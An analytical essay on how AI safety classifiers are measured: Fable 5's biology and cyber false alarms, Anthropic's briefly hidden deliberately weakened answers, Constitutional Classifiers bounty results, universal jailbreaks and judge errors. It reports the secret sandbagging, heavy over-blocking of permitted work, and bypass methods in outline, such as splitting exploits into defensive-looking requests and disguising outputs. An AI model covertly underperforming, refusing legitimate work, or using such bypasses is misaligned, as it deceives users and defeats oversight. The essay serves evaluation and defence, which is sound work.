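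seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small undated test by a pseudonymous author, used harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard exam set.

| Subject | Questions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |
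| Total | 120 | 43 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so Fable 5's safeguards almost certainly caused the blocks. With only 15 questions per subject, even 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%. The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects in the test. The zero block rate for computer security looks odd beside Vals AI's result. A likely reason is that the exam asks about concepts, while Anthropic built its cyber classifiers to stop practical attacks.

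### How near-total blocking averages out to 5%

An invented example shows how the low average and the high rates fit together. Suppose that 4% of 100,000 sessions concern biology.

| Sessions | Number | With a fallback | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4,000 | 3,800 | 95% |
| Everything else | 96,000 | 1,200 | 1.25% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

The two rates, weighted by their shares of sessions, give the average:

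0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 1.25% = 3.8% + 1.2% = 5%

A biology session is 76 times as likely as any other session to trigger a fallback, so the average fallback rate depends heavily on the share of sessions that are about biology. If that share doubled to 8%, the average would rise to 8.75% without any change to the classifiers.

Anthropic's 5% is a share of sessions, and the same events could give a different rate as a share of requests or users. If each session has 20 requests and the classifiers flag one request in each affected session, they flag 0.25% of all requests. If they flag every request in those sessions, the rate is 5%.

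The effect on users depends on how the fallbacks are spread among them. Suppose the 100,000 sessions are one month's use by 2,500 people with 40 sessions each, and 100 of them account for all the biology sessions. The table compares this scenario with one in which every session has the same 5% chance of a fallback.

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a fallback | 5% | 5% |
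| Users with at least one such session in the month | 87% | 42% |
| Average number of such sessions for a biology user | 2 | 38 |
| Average number of such sessions for any other user | 2 | 0.5 |

The concentrated case affects fewer people, but it makes Fable 5 nearly useless to 100 of them. A company that published only the share of users with a fallback would make that case look better. Publishing how fallbacks are distributed across users, such as how many users had one in more than half of their sessions, would be more informative.

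A false-alarm rate per request also understates the risk to long sessions. An AI agent working on a large programming task may send hundreds of requests, and one refusal can stop the whole job. If the classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, and these errors are independent, a task with 500 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one interruption.

### Hidden limits and a new cyber classifier

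At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original statement that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development at other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that users would get a deliberately weakened answer without notice, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

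Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Willison (2026) quotes the apology it gave to the magazine WIRED in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. From 11 June, the revised system card describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model for these requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to withstand more attacks because users can probe it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests and raise very few false alarms. The company warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false alarms until it improved the classifiers.

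The hidden version had fewer false alarms, but each one could do more damage. Someone who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request or use another model, but without the notice they may build on a weakened answer. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% figure, because users can't report errors they don't notice. The policy also gave the other 99.97% a reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, and a count of false alarms doesn't include that loss of trust.

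On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code.

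Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The 99% figure is recall on one known technique, so it doesn't measure how many other attacks the classifier would catch. The fix interrupted programmers more often, although the technique had given attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

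### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, described harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

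How much such a cut lowers the total number of fallbacks depends on how many of them biology had caused. Take two invented products, a chat product where biology causes 80% of fallbacks and a developer platform where it causes 10%. If biology fallbacks fall by 85% on both and nothing else changes, the totals fall by:

Chat product: 0.80 × 85% = 68%

Developer platform: 0.10 × 85% = 8.5%

Developers whose fallbacks came mostly from the cyber classifiers would therefore have noticed little difference in August, when Anthropic changed only the biology safeguards.

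The 85% reduction is an average over very different users. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, it would cut biology sessions with a fallback from 3,800 to 570, and the overall rate from 5% to 1.8%. Those 570 sessions could be spread over all 100 biology users, at about six each, or they could all belong to 15 virologists who each still have 38 a month, the same as before. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since Anthropic still blocks professional research.

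#### Fallbacks and false positives

Anthropic presents the update as a reduction in false positives, but the 85% figure counts all fallbacks, including those that stop real misuse. If misuse is rare, nearly all fallbacks are false alarms, and the two counts will be close. But a handful of harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones would hardly affect the percentage, even if the new classifier let them all through.

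The fallback rate can also fall without the classifier improving. For example, biologists may stop asking once they learn that Fable 5 won't help them. On the API, a false alarm may cause a refusal instead of a fallback, so a count of fallbacks alone could miss it.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often the launch classifier or its replacement missed harmful requests. It says only that Anthropic verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have increased misses. Anthropic instead describes training a better classifier, and its account of the retraining makes that plausible, but readers would need recall before and after the update to check that misses didn't increase.

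### What Anthropic reported for later versions

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and revised cyber safeguards. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) says the cyber safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. The safeguards let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with.

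Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The 85% drop is probably the August improvement reported again, since the biology safeguards hadn't changed. The cyber figure covers only some users, so it doesn't show how interventions changed for the rest.

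The cyber results in the Fable 5.1 card are more useful than the August announcement because they cover both kinds of error. One chart shows the classifiers' recall on harmful cyber requests, which reaches the top of the scale. Another shows the share of purely defensive sessions they block, based on sessions sampled from earlier models' traffic and labelled by a language model. Fable 5.1 blocks far fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The card has no matching section on how well the biology classifiers catch harmful requests.

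The card also reports how often the models refused harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.59% on Claude.ai, and Fable 5.1 refused 0% and 0.34%. Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the figures cover only the models' own refusals and don't reflect what a biology student using Fable 5 in June would have experienced.

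Anthropic also uses "false positive" in two ways. The August announcement applies the term to very low-risk requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. The September card defines false positives as uses the classifier is "not intended to block" and mentions precautionary blocks separately. The question about giraffes would be a false positive under the first definition but might not be under the second, because Anthropic had meant to block almost all biology at launch. Under the second definition, a company could lower its false-positive rate just by widening the range of requests it intends to block.

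The blocking continues in the next version, whose safeguards automatically send many cyber and biology queries to less capable models, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Teams whose legitimate work is disrupted can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes.

### The expected cost of errors

Whether a given number of false alarms is too many depends on what they cost and what misses would cost. Let C_fp be the cost of flagging a harmless request and C_fn the cost of missing a harmful one, each compared with the right decision. If a share b of requests is harmful, and the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, the expected cost per request is:

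Expected cost = (1 − b) × f × C_fp + b × (1 − r) × C_fn

The same costs determine the best threshold. Take a single request that has a probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because the flag is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when:

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which is the same as:

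p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a deployer doesn't need to put a price on either.

| A miss compared with a false alarm | Flag when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 1.5 times as bad | 40% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 9,999 times as bad | 0.01% |
| 999,999 times as bad | 0.0001% (1 in a million) |

The rule gives a reason for Anthropic's "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. If a miss could contribute to a biological attack and a false alarm only means that Opus answers instead, even a very small probability of harm justifies a flag. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 biology requests is harmful and the classifier can't tell which. Blocking all of them minimises expected harm if a miss is at least 99,999 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback. That ratio seems plausible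 for biological weapons but absurd for plagiarism.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the action that follows. Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, and an unnecessary refusal is ten times as bad as an unnecessary fallback. The best threshold is then a 0.1% probability of misuse for a product that falls back and about 1% for one that refuses. Setting different thresholds would be risky, since attackers would move to the more lenient product. Developers can turn on automatic fallback on the API, which would be a better way to reduce the harm from false alarms there.

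The harm from a miss depends on what the attacker gains. The requests in Amazon's report had little value to an attacker, because other models could do the same work. But the bypass led to the suspension of Anthropic's two best models for more than two weeks. A company that sets thresholds by its own losses may therefore choose differently from one that considers only the harm to the public.

The rule also requires accurate probabilities, and a classifier's scores may not be accurate in deployment. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If only 1 in 1,000 requests in deployment is harmful, a request that scores 0.4 has about a 0.07% chance of being harmful. A deployer has to correct the scores for the base rate before comparing them with the threshold.

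### The cost ratio hidden in F1

Developers who choose the threshold with the highest F1 also choose a cost ratio, usually without mentioning it. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more item adds 1 to the denominator. If the item has a probability p of being harmful, it also adds 2p to the numerator on average. The extra flag therefore raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. On a large test set, the threshold that gives the highest F1 follows this rule:

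Flag when p > (best F1) / 2

With a best F1 of 0.8, the threshold is 0.4. Putting this into the cost rule gives the implied ratio:

C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn) = 0.4, so C_fn / C_fp = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

The developer has treated a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A biology classifier tuned this way would let through a request with a 39% chance of helping someone build a weapon.

The general formula is C_fn / C_fp = (2 − best F1) / best F1. The ratio is 1.1 for a detector with a best F1 of 0.95 and 3 for one with a best F1 of 0.5. It depends on how well the detector separates the two groups in the test set, not on how serious the harm is. Maximising F1 would weight a miss 999 times as heavily as a false alarm only if the best achievable F1 were 0.002. Maximising accuracy is no better, since it always weights the two errors equally.

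A deployer should state how harmful a missed case of misuse is relative to a false alarm, and set the threshold from that ratio rather than by maximizing F1. A developer who publishes results at the best-F1 threshold could also report the ratio that threshold implies.

### Was the broad blocking justified?

Anthropic's main argument is that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, biologists who used the apps lost little, because Opus 4.8 would have been the best generally available Claude model for them anyway. Everyone else got a better model sooner. The August update came about two months after launch, so Anthropic seems to have estimated the delay honestly.

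Second, Anthropic says many jailbreaks unblock only a narrow range of behaviour, so with a wide margin they tend to expose requests that were probably harmless anyway. Tests of Fable 5.1 give this some support. Outside red-teamers got useful pieces of exploits by splitting the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four sessions they produced a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A wider margin would presumably have caught more of those pieces but also blocked more defensive work. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5's help, so the additional protection might not have made much difference.

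Users objected mostly to lost work. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that set off the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

False alarms could do scientists a lot of harm. In one exercise described in the Fable 5 system card, biologists paired with AI experts used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against a crop disease. They finished in 16 hours what graders thought would take 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. When a model speeds up work this much, missing an attacker's request is more dangerous, but wrongly flagging a researcher's request also does more harm. Both harms can grow as models improve, so a stronger model doesn't automatically justify a lower threshold for flagging requests.

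The objection about trust applied mainly to the hidden safeguard. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its views, while it calls the hidden limits damaging. Willison welcomed the change to visible safeguards but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restrictions on AI development entirely. I think the critics were right about the hidden limits, and Anthropic conceded as much. The case for broad visible blocking at launch is much stronger, at least where users got a fallback.

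The August update is harder to judge. In the invented example, it prevents 3,230 unnecessary fallbacks per 100,000 sessions. If a missed harmful request is a million times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, one additional miss in 31 million sessions would cancel the benefit. No ordinary test set could detect an increase that small, but published recall for both classifiers would at least rule out a large one.

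Verification programmes could reduce false alarms without raising the threshold for everyone. A request about growing a virus is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a vetted vaccine researcher, so the same relative weight on false alarms and missed misuse can justify blocking it for an anonymous user and answering it for the researcher. Anthropic planned to start its biology programme with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. Students and independent scientists may find it harder to qualify, and would then face more of the remaining false alarms.

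## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: testing against attackers who adapt

A detector's recall is measured on prompts written before the test began. An *adaptive attacker* changes their attempts in response to what the detector blocks, and so will write prompts that no test set contains. Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both on fixed prompts and against people it paid to break through. One version blocked over 95% of synthetic jailbreaks. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind, one team found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on many harmful requests, in less than a week.

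### Why attacks succeed despite a high block rate

A test on fixed prompts averages over attempts, but an attacker needs only one success, as in the earlier example of 50 rephrased requests. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 99% of attempts blocked, p is 0.01, and 100 attempts succeed at least once 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of the time.

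| Share of attempts blocked | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success can be much lower or much higher than the table's figures. Suppose one of 100 known methods always works and the other 99 never do. A test with one prompt per method gives a block rate of 99%. An attacker who picks one method at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. One who picks at random before each of the 100 attempts, with repeats allowed, has a 63% chance, and one who tries every method on the list is certain to succeed.

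Skilled attackers can adapt their methods instead of working through a list, because they learn something about the detector each time it blocks them. A method that works usually keeps working until the developer blocks it, and attackers can share it. Most other people know few methods and soon give up or lose their accounts.

Independence also matters when an attacker needs several answers. If each of ten questions independently has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the attacker will get detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the classifiers, uses a similar model to argue that these safeguards could greatly reduce the help available for long processes. A universal jailbreak undermines that argument because the same method gets most of the answers. This is why Anthropic's red-teaming looks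 for universal jailbreaks in particular.

### The first system, February 2025

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help anyone buy restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers that illustrate the rules. The researchers translate and rephrase these examples, turn them into jailbreaks, and train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can cut it off. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training data.

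Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them actively participated over two months. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic cites "over 3,000 hours". An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much harmful detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

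None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. Only four reports had an answer to the hardest question, while over 30 had an answer to the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have made the system look much stronger or weaker.

One report did seem to answer all ten, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response. They reasonably didn't count this against the classifier, but a deployer should count such failures against the system, because an attacker can exploit a software error just as well as a weak classifier.

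The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version whose rules covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

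The two best-known results, no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours and a 0.38-point rise in refusals, therefore come from different systems. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, far less than the prototype's 44% but more than four times the 0.38-point figure Anthropic usually quotes.

#### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a version of Claude protected by the new classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

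Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. These are fair points, but the challenge lasted only a week, and a serious attacker could keep going for months.

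### The second system, January 2026

Further testing had found two weaknesses in the original design by the time Cunningham and colleagues published its successor. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier missed it. The exchange classifier described earlier addresses both by reading the answer together with the prompt. In the final version, a probe inside the model screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make a decision.

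Cunningham and colleagues ran paid red-teaming on four systems, this time with eight questions. They call an attack method a *high-risk vulnerability* if it gets a system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
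| Rebuilt earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The final version used 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt earlier design, which is probably the clearest improvement. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% in the rebuilt design to the 0.05% given in the abstract, a much smaller drop than from the 0.38% of 2025. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

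The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it appears from the table. If it were no better than the rebuilt design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of progress. But the researchers replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, which makes the comparison less reliable.

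The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak holds only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight target questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define one as a method that consistently works on a majority of them. The high-risk vulnerability in the final version yielded answers to at least six, so it seems to qualify.

The table shows no method that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions. According to another footnote, however, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Paid participants had sent it 569,000 queries without finding one.

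### Outside testing of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reports a recall of 0.838 for the agent's reasoning monitor. It also describes a test in which sixteen red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tried to get past the whole set of safeguards. They made 179 submissions, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided that its policy allowed the content.

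The figure of 16 out of 179 is not a 9% success rate, because the red-teamers chose what to submit. They considered 69 of the submissions safe, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. A submission could also contain several conversations, and OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations the red-teamers had in all.

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and fixing. Its testing began with an older model and an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, which allowed attackers to get past some layers but not all.

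These results help show whether a detector's misses share a method, which recall doesn't measure. The monitor missed about 16% of the harmful examples in its test. If those misses were random, an attacker would get an occasional answer without knowing which question would work next, but if they all shared one method, the attacker could use it to get every answer. The seven universal attacks show that early versions had weaknesses of the second kind. Patching them blocks seven known attacks but doesn't show how many others remain. If several teams working separately kept finding the same attacks, that would suggest that few others remained.

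### What different measures capture

Researchers have used or proposed several measures of how well safeguards resist attackers. Each can change while the safeguards stay the same.

| Measure | What can change it when the safeguards stay the same |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The mix of attempts, and how many would have failed anyway |
| Number of universal jailbreaks found | How long people search, and how many questions a method has to answer |
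| Expert hours to the first one | The experts' skill, tools and access, and which attacks are already public |
| Quality of the help obtained | The grader, and what attackers can already get elsewhere |
| Time to patch | Whether the clock starts at first use or at the first report |

Attack success rates are easy to measure but hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts and found that only about 16% worked even on a model with no safeguards or safety training. The red-teamers had probably changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer useful. The full set of safeguards reduced the success rate to 0.5%. A reader who saw only that figure would credit the classifiers with blocking many prompts that would have failed anyway.

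Testing on a large set of requests makes the average more representative, but the average still hides where attacks succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concludes that the remaining weaknesses are larger than aggregate figures suggest. When an attacker can retry, the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked matters more than the share of attempts that worked.

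Answer quality matters because getting past a detector can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The best attacks avoid most of this loss. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute's universal jailbreaks extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

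Companies can also use the quality of the output to argue that an apparent jailbreak doesn't count. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic dismissed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 partly because the output contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks makes this reasoning explicit by scoring how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first is rated "informational", however widely it works. Considering first what a jailbreak adds to existing tools seems the right way to estimate harm, but the company whose product is at fault shouldn't be the only one scoring it.

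How long a jailbreak stays useful depends on how fast the company fixes it. Take an invented team of attackers who start searching again after every patch. The share of time in which they have a working jailbreak is:

Time to patch / (time to find + time to patch)

If attackers need one day to find a jailbreak and the company needs 14 days to fix it, they have a working jailbreak 93% of the time. Making the search take five days reduces this to 74%, while shortening the fix to one day instead reduces it to 50%. The time to fix must be measured from when attackers first succeed, because measuring from the day the company receives a report underestimates it. OpenAI describes a team that looks for jailbreaks in its traffic, on social media and through a bounty, and fixes them, but the ChatGPT agent system card doesn't report how long this takes.

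### How expert time has changed

The UK AI Security Institute mostly reports how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested. The table combines figures from the Trends Report, coverage of a 2026 test, and *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team.

| System | Type of request | Expert time |
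|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological misuse / other harms | About 5 hours / 10 minutes |
| Recent models from two providers | The same kind of request | About 30 minutes / 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber offence | 6 hours |

The time experts needed to break a model rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, about 40-fold. This is the most quoted of these results, but it compares only two models. The experts broke the earlier one with a public attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. They had to develop a new attack for the later model. Still, known attacks no longer worked on the later model, which is real progress against people who can only copy them.

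The third row shows how any single figure for a model can mislead. A company could truthfully say that experts needed five hours to break its safeguards, even though other kinds of harmful request took them ten minutes. Davies attributes such differences to how much effort companies put into guarding against particular dangers. The Institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

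The GPT-5.5 figure is newer but covers a different kind of misuse, so it doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked, so there is no confirmed time to patch.

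Expert hours are also becoming harder to interpret because programs now do more of the searching for jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team at the UK AI Security Institute using a program that sent a model thousands of prompts until one worked. In February 2026, the Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. Nobody has a good way to convert GPU hours into expert hours, and a large search is reassuring only if the company also reports what it found.

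### Whose hours?

The hours needed to break a safeguard arguably depend as much on the red-teamers as on the safeguard. Experts, for example, broke the two-stage cascade after the bounty's participants had failed. The hours also depend on what the red-teamers can see. The Institute could read OpenAI's policy text and its monitors' reasoning, which made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for an outsider. Anthropic's participants learned which of their answers had passed, and later participants also received sample questions with the grading criteria.

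The first programme paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, which is low for people with rare skills. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Anthropic later raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and shifted the money towards methods that got answers to more questions.

A total also hides how the hours are distributed. The 183 participants in the first programme averaged about 26 hours each, and the 339 in the public challenge about 11. The four universal jailbreaks against the rebuilt earlier design took 27 hours on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. Many participants probably stopped before they had worked long enough to find such an attack. A company could accumulate a large total from a thousand people working three hours each and still learn little about an attacker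 who keeps trying for a month.

Even if every hour were equally productive, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak would be limited evidence, because by the rule of three that result is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

The effort needed to break a system is most useful for comparing systems when the same team attacks them with the same tools and access, as in the Institute's tests. Such comparisons also go out of date. Davies, who calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", says attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders improve. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take much less now, and a company would have to repeat the test to find out.

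### Scores on public and new prompts

Detectors can also do well on a fixed test because developers train on public collections of jailbreaks and researchers often test on the same ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian had the smallest gap between the two sets, 6.5 points.

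Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. These percentages are approximate because the listed sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total. The difference in mix can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, however. Even if Qwen3Guard classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful public prompts, compared with at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

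Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts. Another likely reason is that the new prompts are different in kind, since many present a harmful request as research or business, which makes it harder to recognise. Qwen3Guard caught over 80% of the roughly 330 harmful prompts that the BELLS-O researchers wrote themselves, if its "controversial" label counts as a flag, so new wording alone evidently doesn't prevent it from catching most harmful prompts. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to write new prompts that closely match the public ones in subject and style.

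Young proposes ranking detectors mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts. The gap between a detector's accuracy on old and new prompts is a poor basis for ranking, because a detector that does badly on both will also have a small gap. The Granite Guardian model with the smallest gap sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. Accuracy on the new prompts would be more useful, but only until developers start training on them.

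### Errors by the automated judge

Most of these results depend on a language model deciding whether an answer is harmful enough to count. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels. In one dataset of 330 answers, people considered 73 to be successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, agreed with them 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%. The published scores imply that it marked 85 answers as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful jailbreaks.

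It would therefore have reported a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%. The two rates are close because the two kinds of error partly cancel, but more than a third of the reported successes are wrong. The errors matter more when attacks rarely work, because false alarms can then outnumber real successes, as with OpenAI's automatic labeller.

JADES, the best judge in the comparison, had a recall of about 92% and a false-positive rate of 3.9% on the same dataset. If 20% of attacks really worked, the measured success rate would be 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 3.9%, or 21.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 0.5% worked, it would be 4.3%, more than eight times the true rate. The error would be smaller for a system that replaces blocked answers with a fixed refusal, because any judge should classify that refusal correctly. But the judge could still mislabel answers that get past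 the detector, and a strong and a weak safeguard could look alike if most of their apparent successes were false positives.

Red-teamers also learn to exploit the judge. Sharma and colleagues found that their participants succeeded mainly by rewording questions to be nearly harmless or by getting very long answers, which earned points for their length. They think many high scores greatly overstated how useful the answers were. People can correct such errors by reading the few best attempts, as Anthropic did with the four winners of its public challenge.

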